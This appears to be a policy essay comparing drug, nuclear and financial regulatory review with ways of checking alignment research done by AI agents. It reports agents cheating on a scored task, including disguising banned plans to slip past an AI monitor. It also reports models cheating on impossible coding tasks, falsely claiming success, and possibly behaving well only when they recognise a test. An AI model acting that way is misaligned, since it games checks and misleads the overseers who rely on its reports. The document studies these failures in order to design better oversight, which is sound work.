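| Ketek | Trial doctors | The submitted trial results | FDA, starting with the largest sites | False records | FDA inspection | 1 year from the first patient |
| Aducanumab | Biogen and its trial sites | Biogen's analyses | No sample; the FDA had data from both trials | Doubtful conclusion | FDA statistician and outside advisers | Known before approval |
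| NuScale | NuScale | Some accidents, using the NRC's own models | NRC staff and advisory committee | Conclusion based on an incomplete analysis | Advisory committee | About 3 years from the application |
| Davis-Besse | FirstEnergy | The risk of a delayed shutdown | NRC inspectors | False records; a risk estimate that left out corrosion | Chance discovery during a repair | At least 4 years |
| Hamaoka | Chubu Electric and its contractor | No simulations of its own, as far as is known | Chubu Electric | Selection | Informant | About 13 years |
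| Wirecard | Wirecard, its trustee and the banks | Parts of the accounts | EY | False records | Journalists, then the banks' replies to EY | About 5 years from the first newspaper articles |
| KPMG | KPMG | Nothing; inspectors read audit files | PCAOB, but KPMG knew its choices | Selection, since KPMG reworked the listed audits | Someone inside the firm | About 2 years |
| Ranbaxy | Ranbaxy | Nothing, as far as is known | Ranbaxy, until the FDA inspected | False records | Former employee | Start unknown; almost a year after the directors knew |

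### What recalculation can find

Rerunning a company's numbers should reveal mistakes in the analysis, but seldom invented data or a biased choice of results. The cases mostly fit this. The FDA's statistician reanalysed genuine data and found weaknesses in Biogen's explanation. NRC staff simulated a leak under harsher conditions and found that NuScale's design handled it badly. Nobody discovered the false records at Wirecard, Ranbaxy or Davis-Besse by redoing a calculation.

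These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because in several of them nobody tried an independent analysis. For example, the NRA doesn't appear to have run its own earthquake simulations, so Hamaoka shows only that checking the 20 submitted waves was not enough.

Reviewers have also caught fabricated and selectively reported results by examining documents alone. The FDA became suspicious of the Indian laboratory Synchron after comparing blood results from several companies' applications. In the 1990s it found from a trial's protocol that the company had left out a planned analysis with an unfavourable result. In both cases, reviewers could compare the submission with material the company had not chosen for that purpose, either other firms' data or a plan written before the results. Without such material, they would mostly have been checking the company's calculations.

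Recalculation can also miss honest errors. NRC staff could not simulate NuScale's diluted-water problem until someone had thought of it, and the problem became prominent only because of the advisory committee.

### Warnings that reviewers overrode or put off

In at least four cases, reviewers had serious doubts before they let the product, plant or accounts through. The clearest case is the drug Ketek, for which the Senate Committee on Finance (2006) traced what FDA managers knew. By 19 November 2002, the division reviewing Ketek had concluded that it must exclude the patients of Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor who later pleaded guilty to fraud. Inspectors had found some of the same problems at the second-largest site. The protocol recommended between 4 and 50 patients per site, but 72 sites had enrolled more than 50.

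Six days before the advisory committee met in January 2003, the team leader for Ketek asked the office director how much to tell the committee. The director replied that spending time on these issues was unlikely to be "productive". The FDA then presented the data from every site, including Kirkman-Campbell's, to the committee, which voted for approval by 11 to 1 for pneumonia and sinusitis and by 8 to 4 for bronchitis.

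Some officials told the Senate investigators that there was no time to remove the suspect data and rerun the analysis. That is hard to believe, because the division had seven weeks to exclude one site. Others said that leaving the data out would have raised questions and might have endangered the criminal investigation.

FDA officials later said they had looked at the study only for findings that counted "against the drug", as The Pink Sheet reported. That is a sensible way to use a doubtful safety study, but the advisers who voted didn't know the FDA would use it this way.

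The FDA's statisticians and nearly all its outside advisers objected to aducanumab before the agency approved it. NRC staff let Davis-Besse keep running even though they thought it was probably leaking. EY threatened to qualify its audit opinion on Wirecard in 2017 and then gave a clean one. A more sensitive test would have done little good in these cases unless somebody was willing to act on the result.

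Detection was sometimes the weak point. The NRC suspected cracks at Davis-Besse but had no idea that acid had eaten through the steel. EY had complained about poor documentation but did not know that €1.9 billion was missing. In the Hamaoka and KPMG cases, the regulators learned of the problems only when somebody told them.

Managers are sometimes right to overrule an objection. Reviewers raise doubts about many products that turn out well, but Congress doesn't hold hearings about those products. Finding out whether managers overrule their staff too often would require a record of all objections, including the mistaken ones. Even with a single objection, it can be hard to tell whether it was right. Shanlai Lu's supervisor rejected his dissent on NuScale, and the company later added a device much like the one he wanted, but nobody has shown that the original design was unsafe.

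### What insiders and outsiders found

Insiders or journalists exposed the problem in half of the eight cases, after the formal reviewers had missed it. A larger sample of corporate frauds provides better evidence for this pattern. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, an early version of their research, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that people with an explicit mandate to look for fraud discovered only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards. The law may have made formal checks more effective, but the data ended in 2004, and regulators and auditors were probably looking harder after Enron anyway.

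Inspectors with the power to see patients' charts can find problems even when insiders keep quiet, as the Ketek case shows. The sponsor, its contractor and the review board had all received warnings about Kirkman-Campbell's practice, and none of them told the FDA. Agency inspectors found the problems when they visited in October 2002, less than three months after the agency received the study.

### Failures that never become known

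People can study only the failures that somebody has found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many corporate frauds stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After Enron, these companies had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched them for other scandals.

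The researchers compared how often frauds that began before the end of November 2001 came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the others, and fraud was equally common in both groups, then ordinary scrutiny caught at most one fraud in three. This is a maximum because the extra scrutiny of the former clients probably missed some frauds too.

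The actual estimate was also about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were originally no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supports this, because it found that Andersen was about as rigorous as other auditors. The study also counted alleged frauds that companies had settled out of court, where nobody had proved intent. The share could be quite different for drug trials or nuclear plants.

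This bias affects all three patterns. When a reviewer finds an error by recalculation, the company usually corrects it before approval and few people hear about it, so famous failures understate how useful recalculation is. Overruled warnings may be overrepresented because they leave memos and dissents for investigators to quote, whereas a fault that no reviewer noticed leaves no such record. Newspaper investigations are public from the start, but when an FDA inspector finds a bad site, reviewers may just drop its data, which seldom becomes a scandal.

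NuScale is a useful exception because the NRC published much of the argument. The review led the company to change the riser and the emergency valves, so outside review can improve a design even when the applicant thinks some of the work is unnecessary. The design was cheaper to change because nobody had built the reactor, but that also means we can't yet tell from operating experience whether the changes were enough.

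### Approval before use and checks afterwards

Once a nuclear plant is running, the regulator can end up with much of the burden of proof in practice, regardless of the rules. NuScale needed the NRC's approval, so an unanswered question delayed its certificate. Davis-Besse already had an NRC licence and was earning money, and NRC staff believed they couldn't order a shutdown over a suspected leak without direct proof.

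Approval before use also limits the harm from a late discovery. Hamaoka's misleading figures went undetected for over a decade, but its reactors had been idle since 2011. Wirecard's investors, by contrast, had already bought shares, relying on its audited accounts. This protection depends on the regulator deciding well, though, and the FDA approved both Ketek and aducanumab.

### Public and private reviewers

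Stein and colleagues describe a trade-off between public and private reviewers. A private auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient, but it can expand more quickly than a public body. As a compromise, a public body can appoint the private auditor, which then has to satisfy that body to be chosen again.

Who chooses and pays the reviewer only partly explains how the cases turned out. Wirecard chose and paid both EY, which approved its accounts for years, and KPMG, which reported after a special investigation that it couldn't verify the revenue. KPMG had a narrower job than EY, and investors were waiting for its answer. The NRA, a public body, reviewed Hamaoka for about nine years without discovering that the operator had chosen its evidence selectively. An independent reviewer has less reason to be lenient, but it still needs to know which files to ask for.

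A company's own checkers have the easiest access, but they may not be looking for dishonesty. Chubu Electric acknowledges in its interim report that its internal auditors paid too little attention to the possibility of fraud. In the nuclear division, they mainly checked whether staff had followed the rules and did not sufficiently question whether the rules made sense.

### Physics, statistics and accounting

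A second calculation is most useful where the science is well established. NuScale and NRC staff agreed on most of the physics of boiling water, so they could trace a disagreement to a particular assumption, such as the temperature of the pool or how well boron mixes. They could then look for an experiment that tested that assumption. This works less well for earthquakes, where engineers have to represent details of a future rupture with random numbers.

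In a drug trial, two competent statisticians can analyse the same data and still disagree about whether the drug works. More analysis of the existing data couldn't settle why the two aducanumab trials conflicted. Another trial might have, but it would have taken years.

Company accounts contain both facts, such as a bank balance, and forecasts, such as how much an oil field will produce. Two careful auditors can test the same forecast and accept quite different figures.

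### How soon an error shows

False accounts are often discovered when a company has to produce the cash it claims to have. That can take years if lenders and investors keep supplying money. An honest mistake about future loan losses may stay hidden until the next downturn.

How soon an error in a drug's safety evidence is discovered depends on the type of error. According to the Senate Committee on Finance, Aventis designed the Ketek safety study to detect, with 95% confidence, harms that affect at least one patient in 4,000. If a harm occurs at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no cases among about 12,000 patients taking the drug is (1 − 1/4,000)^12,000, or about 5%. Doctors may discover rarer harms only after many more people have taken the drug.

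It can take much longer to discover that a drug doesn't work. Alzheimer's patients decline with or without treatment, so a doctor can't tell from one patient whether aducanumab slowed the disease. Biogen ended the trial that might have answered the question, and ordinary use of the drug could not replace that trial.

Reactor accidents are so rare that a good record is weak evidence that a safety analysis was right. A reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage per year, ten times the NRC's goal, would still have a 96% chance of running for 40 years without any (0.999⁴⁰). Lesser faults such as leaks and rust can appear sooner, as they did at Davis-Besse, but inspectors have to recognise what they mean. An underestimated earthquake hazard may produce no such signs. If nobody had reported the selection at Hamaoka, a major earthquake might have been the first real test of the company's figure.

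## AI-generated alignment research as evidence for a reviewer

At Hamaoka and Ranbaxy, people inside the company knew how it had produced its figures, and somebody eventually told the regulator. When AI agents do the research, perhaps nobody will know how the results were produced. Developers already use agents to search the literature, write code, run experiments, build tests for misbehaviour and summarise the results. According to Bowkis and colleagues, people at this early stage still choose the goals and judge what the results mean for safety.

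### Research with a score to improve

Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to train ten faults out of small, publicly available models. The faults included deception, leaking private information, and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agent tried again.

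The program scored a method on each test by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It then combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to methods with uneven results. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed 40% on all three would score 40%. The program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

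For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents never saw. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a smaller trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The model they trained scored 65% on a safety audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

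The agents' win over human researchers is less impressive than it sounds. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a score or had a chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

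The experiment had some safeguards that a drug reviewer would recognise. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change once it saw the results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. A later search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method. In others, it copied a test's format or disguised a banned plan to get past the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault. However, Opus 4.8 powered the agents, checked their code and confirmed the cheating, so the true number could be higher if the model fails to detect some of its own cheating.

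The public tests are also only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and their method can't address a fault that nobody has written a test for.

### Research without a clear test

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model no longer resemble the data it was meant for. Agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.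 The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In one paper, they tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The bank's forecast of its loan losses contained the same kind of error, because its figures were right but did not support its conclusion.

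AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the finished papers, although seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to cherry-pick. Subordinate agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the agent in charge caught it each time.

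Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But a second attempt at one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same failures. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

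*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared agents' choices with those of human authors. The agents' ideas fully matched the humans' on 24% of checklist items about the research problem, but on only 5% of items in each of the other categories. The agents also matched the humans poorly on experimental design and better on writing. A different choice isn't necessarily worse, so this is weaker evidence than the authors' rejections.

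### How honest research could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have a clear test of success, from "fuzzy" tasks, on which experts can reasonably disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is consistently poor. They argue that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them was trying to sabotage the work.

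Judging whether a powerful model is safe is a fuzzy task because nobody can safely give it the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the powerful one. In physics, later experiments tend to correct bad judgements, but a developer that misjudges a dangerous model might release it before anyone finds the mistake.

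Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers have this problem too, and say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems much more capable than today's, and it depends on their reasons for thinking AI-generated errors will be harder to find than human ones.

One reason is that developers train models partly on human approval. If reviewers notice coding mistakes but overlook weak assumptions, training will remove the coding mistakes and leave the weak assumptions, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it in research so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29%. The developers caught these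 cases, just as the NeurIPS authors easily saw what was wrong with the agents' papers. Such examples show that agents do bad work, but they don't show that reviewers can't detect it, since errors that nobody detected would be missing from the evidence.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't make. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file called "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name could work out that it is being tested and behave well. A program can search for obvious clues once somebody has thought of them, but models can also pick up clues too subtle for a human reviewer to check.

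Errors are more dangerous when many studies share them. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 10%. Agents built on the same model are likely to share assumptions. A developer could use models from different companies, but their errors may still not be independent, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways as Opus 4.8.

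The volume of research makes shared errors harder to spot. A reviewer would need about 800 hours to read the 1,601 short papers from the experiment on ten faults, at half an hour each. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. That would reduce the reading, but reviewers would depend on the agent's judgement about what to keep.

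Finally, a safety argument might use concepts that people can't follow. If the argument is a mathematical proof, a computer can verify it even if nobody understands it. People would still have to judge whether the theorem implies anything useful about the model's behaviour.

### What machines can check

The best reply to this argument is that much alignment research can be broken into crisp tasks. Chen and colleagues consider their own experiment comparatively safe to automate because they judged methods by tests chosen in advance rather than by human opinion. A reviewer can rerun the code and recalculate the score, and neither fatigue nor good writing will affect the result.

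Mechanical checks leave people with fewer judgements to make, but some of the hardest remain, including which tests to use. When the agents trained a model against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A reviewer who reran that test would have confirmed a correct but misleading score.

AI can also help with some of these judgements. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that records every step and lets separate "audit agents" examine the record. The researchers planted errors in the system's work and asked people to find them. Findings from people with an audit agent were nine times as likely to match a planted error as findings from people with only the paper and code. The audit agents also found that the system had once gained access to test data while building a model.

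This is encouraging, but the planted errors had known answers, and the system's projects were in fields such as astronomy, biology and economics. An audit agent may also miss the same errors as the agent it checks. AI reviewers did reject the two NeurIPS papers, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether those reviewers recognise quality or would have rejected good papers too.

### How much people still read

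Most figures on how much AI output people read come from the developers, and they measure different things. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Anthropic says that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of these. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people review at most about one in a million of all records. At OpenAI, monitors passed on between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding records for further review.

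These figures are about monitoring for harmful behaviour, so the researcher who assigned a task may still read the results even if no safety reviewer sees the record. But some staff say they read much less than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A few such remarks can't show how common this is.

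Bodkin and colleagues also measured code review, without relying on developers' own reports, in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. In the nine months to June 2026, another person reviewed about 80% of accepted changes without detectable AI use, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when they weighted projects by their number of regular contributors.

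Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell more sharply, to 36% of the early 2024 level by June 2026 for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but longer changes could also lower the rate. Someone who leaves four comments on a 1,000-line change and four on a 2,500-line change has cut the rate by 60%, perhaps without reading any less carefully. Open-source projects may also differ from the private work of AI companies.

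### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent experts. The auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a model's training, study it, and call a meeting of about 90 minutes at short notice. Staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them would have to understand each important part. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the field knows.

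A team that failed would have to pause any release that relied on the work until it could show that it understood the work. A team that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything. Staff could appeal, and managers could not punish individuals for a poor result.

The auditors would need a modest sample to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

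One of the paper's invented examples shows why auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team gives a good description of its system for ranking trained models, and says that the system leaves out unfinished runs. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, the team finds that the system instead fills in missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could rank first.

In another example, an engineer can't justify discarding an odd test result but still passes, because he understands what he did. A pass would therefore show that somebody understands the research, but not that the research is right. Nobody has tried the audits at an AI company yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that if the pilot found no problems, they couldn't tell whether staff understood their work well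 or the audit was a poor test.

### What a reviewer would receive

A developer relying on this research could give an outside reviewer the code, complete logs, results and a written safety case. The code should let the reviewer repeat the experiments. The agents in the NeurIPS study supplied a single script that reproduced all their results, though it was in a sprawling set of folders.

The logs should cover every attempt, including the failures, so that the reviewer can tell whether a good result came from a single attempt or was the best of 150. They should also record the agents' instructions, the versions of the models, and any human help. Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, disclosed that they had given the agents a later deadline and asked them to rewrite unclear papers. Software can save all this automatically, whereas at Hamaoka the contractor left the rejected earthquake waves out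 of its reports. The results should include the models' original answers as well as the scores, because a scoring program can be wrong.

The safety case would have to explain why these results show that the model is safe enough for a particular use. It should identify the assumptions that several studies share and estimate how likely the conclusion is to be wrong. The reviewer can't check this reasoning by rerunning the code. People now write most of these assessments, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of the writing, possibly using concepts that human reviewers don't know.

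## Which features of review would carry over to AI-generated alignment research

A reviewer with the developer's code, logs and safety case would still need ways to test them and the power to demand anything missing. Regulators of drugs, nuclear reactors and financial accounts have both, and several proposals for AI borrow from them.

### Proposals to copy other regulators

The FDA is the usual model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that the agency's drug approval process depends on. A drug is an identifiable molecule. The regulator knows who makes it and can see that a trial is taking place. The regulator also knows most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and these usually occur often enough to measure.

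The most capable AI models don't meet these conditions well. A developer or customer can alter a model after approval by training it further or connecting it to new software, and it isn't clear how large a change makes it a new product. Somebody could also steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials can sit harmlessly on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles, which are that rigorous testing and limits on development would be hard to enforce and that nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

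Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. The United States began regulating drugs in 1906 without the power to keep most of them off the market, and it didn't require proof that they worked until 1962. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience in this way is a poor plan if the first serious failure does lasting damage. *Certified Safe* (2024) is somewhat more favourable. It calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI, but it also recommends that regulators do a good deal of groundwork first.

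AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's methods suit particular applications of AI better than general-purpose models, whose possible harms are too varied to list in advance. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. The report attributes the FDA's leverage over companies to its control over what they may sell. Similar control over AI releases would come late for alignment research, because developers use new models internally before releasing them.

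A review method can be worth studying even if the regulatory regime it belongs to doesn't suit AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) borrows from several industries and proposes four levels of audit for AI companies, from a short test of one system to continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to cheat.

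| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; mostly tests of one system from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; internal documents, sample logs and interviews | Sloppy work; cherry-picked results | Faults in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
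| 3 | Several years; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; unannounced visits and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already carry out the first level but that the two highest were not yet feasible. Moving up the levels mainly adds protection against deception, which helps less with AI-generated research because the developer may sincerely believe a wrong result. Even at level 3, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty, and surprise visits or hardware checks seem unlikely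 to remove them.

### Complete records, including discarded runs

Of the eight features, source records carry over best. In a drug trial, their reliability depends on the person who writes them. An AI agent's software can log every attempt automatically, so keeping a complete list of discarded runs would take almost no effort.

The developer would still control the logs, so someone could edit them or run experiments outside the logging system. To guard against editing, the developer could send the reviewer a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changed the log later, the code would no longer match the file.

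The reviewer could look for unlogged experiments by comparing the logs with the use of computer chips. Suppose a developer's chips ran for 100,000 hours in a month and its logs account for 92,000. The missing 8,000 hours would be enough for 16,000 half-hour experiments. Brundage and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting and warn that it is technically difficult. They expect auditors at the lower levels to take the company's figures largely on trust.

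Developers also need a reason to keep the records. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies may not document some of their internal testing. The AI Now Institute thinks a legal duty to document would be a large improvement by itself, partly because investigators could use the documents if something went wrong.

### Analyses fixed in advance

A drug company can't see the results of a two-year trial before it writes the analysis plan, but an AI agent can finish an experiment in half an hour, look at the result and then write a plan to fit. The agent's plan therefore gives reviewers little assurance unless complete, time-stamped logs show that the agent had not already run the experiment when it wrote the plan.

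Before the final tests on which the safety case relies, the developer should specify the model version, the questions, the scoring method and the result that would count as a failure. The agents should have had no access to the questions. Fixing every analysis in advance would be pointless, because agents may try thousands of ideas and most of that work is a search for something worth testing properly.

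*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) suggests another use for advance commitments. Before training a model, a developer would predict what it will be able to do, then compare the prediction with what the finished model can do. If the model turned out much more capable than predicted, a reviewer would have reason to doubt the developer's other claims to understand it.

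Deciding what the final tests should measure is harder. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA can judge a drug against an agreed endpoint, although people argued for decades over what those endpoints should be. Alignment research has no agreed endpoint. A developer might commit to an honesty test in advance and report the score faithfully, but the score still might not predict well how the model would behave with access to a bank's computers. The FDA had a similar problem with Aduhelm, which removed plaque without clearly helping patients.

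Advance plans are therefore worth requiring for final tests, as long as the developer doesn't choose those tests alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria.

### The reviewer's own calculations

Unlike a drug regulator, a reviewer of AI research could often repeat the experiments and get almost exactly the same results if the developer kept the code, the models and the random numbers used.

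Suppose agents have run 3,000 experiments and the reviewer reruns 30 of them, chosen at random. Some of the reported results are flawed, perhaps because an agent recorded the wrong score, and a rerun always exposes the flaw. If 5% of the results are flawed, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

If only 1% are flawed, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and the reviewer would have to rerun about 285 experiments to raise it to 95%.

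The reviewer might be able to rerun every small experiment instead of a sample. If each of the 3,000 takes half an hour on one chip, 100 chips could finish them all in 15 hours. Training a large model is far too expensive to repeat this way, so the reviewer would depend more on the logs for results from large training runs.

Rerunning the experiments won't reveal a flaw they all share. Imagine that all 3,000 use the same scoring program, which mistakenly counts a refusal to answer as an honest answer. Every score is wrong, but the reviewer could rerun the whole set and get the same scores. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the scoring program or write another one and compare the results.

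A reviewer short of time would probably ask an AI system to write that second program. If the reviewer used the same model as the developer, or a similar one, the new program could easily contain the same mistake. The NRC's code and NuScale's were also developed from the same earlier code, but the engineers could test both against experiments with steam and water. The nearest equivalent for the marking programs is to have people write some sample answers, mark them by hand and check that both programs give the same marks.

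For AI models, the reviewer's own calculations would work only for behaviour that someone has thought to test. The NRC could simulate an accident that had never happened because it had a well-tested theory of how water and heat behave. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. The calculations would therefore be very good at showing that reported results are genuine, but much less good at showing that the model is safe.

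### Samples the developer doesn't choose

KPMG's partners improved the audits they knew inspectors would examine. A reviewer of AI research could prevent this fairly easily by choosing log entries at random without announcing the choice. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits in which auditors would study a piece of research before its authors knew it had been chosen.

The reviewer would also need to know which models exist. A developer may have many versions of a model, including some that only its own staff use, and an audit might cover only the best-behaved one. Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical tests to confirm that the model the auditors examined is the one customers receive. For alignment research, the reviewer would want to confirm that the models examined are the ones that did the research.

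Unlike FDA inspectors, reviewers of AI-generated research would have to hide an inspection from the model as well as from the company if the model can recognise a test. Carpenter and Ezell cite concerns that training could lead advanced models to behave well during tests and differently in use. A model that can recognise a test has an advantage like the one KPMG got from its list of audits due for inspection. Reviewers could, for example, make tests closely resemble ordinary work or examine records of the ordinary work itself.

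An inspector also needs a right of access. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting embedded outside auditors, according to Bodkin and colleagues, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also restrict it. Brundage and colleagues propose that, as in financial auditing, an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. This rule would put little pressure on a developer unless the developer needed a favourable report, for example to get permission to release a model.

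Random sampling would carry over easily, but inspection would need a law and enough staff. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners employed by US government agencies in 2022, and they find no similar degree of oversight of AI developers.

### Liability for false statements

To punish a lie to a regulator, prosecutors usually have to prove that somebody knew the statement was false, which was already difficult in the Ketek case. It would be even harder if an AI agent had left out the unfavourable results and the employee who signed the report had never looked at them. The employee would have believed the report was true, and a court can't punish the agent.

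The NRC's accuracy rule is a better precedent because it applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In finance, the chief executive also has to certify the accounts personally. Regulators could similarly require an AI developer to name an executive who certifies that the logs include every run, that the report gives the number of attempts behind each result, and that the model tested is the one in use.

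These are facts that an inspector can check. A statement that a model is "aligned" is closer to an opinion, and a developer could defend it as honestly held even after the model had done harm. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that the people whose knowledge regulators certify in nuclear power, drug manufacturing and finance work with systems that rest on well-understood principles. An executive who certified an AI model's behaviour would have far fewer such principles to rely on.

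One weakness of the NRC's duty to report identified dangers is that it rewards ignorance. Under a similar law, a developer that let agents do the research and never read the results would have nothing to report, so the law would also have to require developers to examine the results.

Fines may not be enough to change the behaviour of very rich companies. The AI Now Institute says large technology firms treat fines as a budget item. Drug companies have a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they will need it to approve their next product. Liability would carry over if it could delay a release and covered careless errors of fact, since a law that punished only deliberate lies would miss much of what could go wrong with AI-generated research.

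### Outside panels and published reasons

NuScale's boron problem showed the value of having an outside panel review an application as a whole. Such a panel could be even more useful for AI-generated research, where the worst mistake might be a false assumption shared by thousands of experiments. Rerunning the experiments won't reveal the mistake, but an expert might find it by asking why anyone believes the assumption.

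Such a panel needs experts who don't depend on the developer, and it needs to see the evidence both for and against the product, which the FDA's advisers on Ketek did not. Independent experts may be harder to find in AI, since many of the people who know the most work for the companies. Panel members may also disagree about what a test result means, with no established theory to settle the matter. A vote wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but a regulator should still want to know if half the panel was unconvinced.

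Publishing the reasons for decisions serves a similar purpose. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained about how the US government was evaluating models under a White House order on frontier AI. It said models had been withheld from the market and then re-released, but nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes vetting AI models before release, so it had reason to stress the flaws. But people who favour vetting should worry too, because other developers can't learn from an unexplained decision and outside experts can't find mistakes in it.

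Some details would have to stay secret, including methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. The redactions in the NuScale documents show that this has a drawback. Panels and published reasons are still well worth copying, because they are among the few features of review that directly address whether the conclusion follows from the results.

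### Checking the private reviewers

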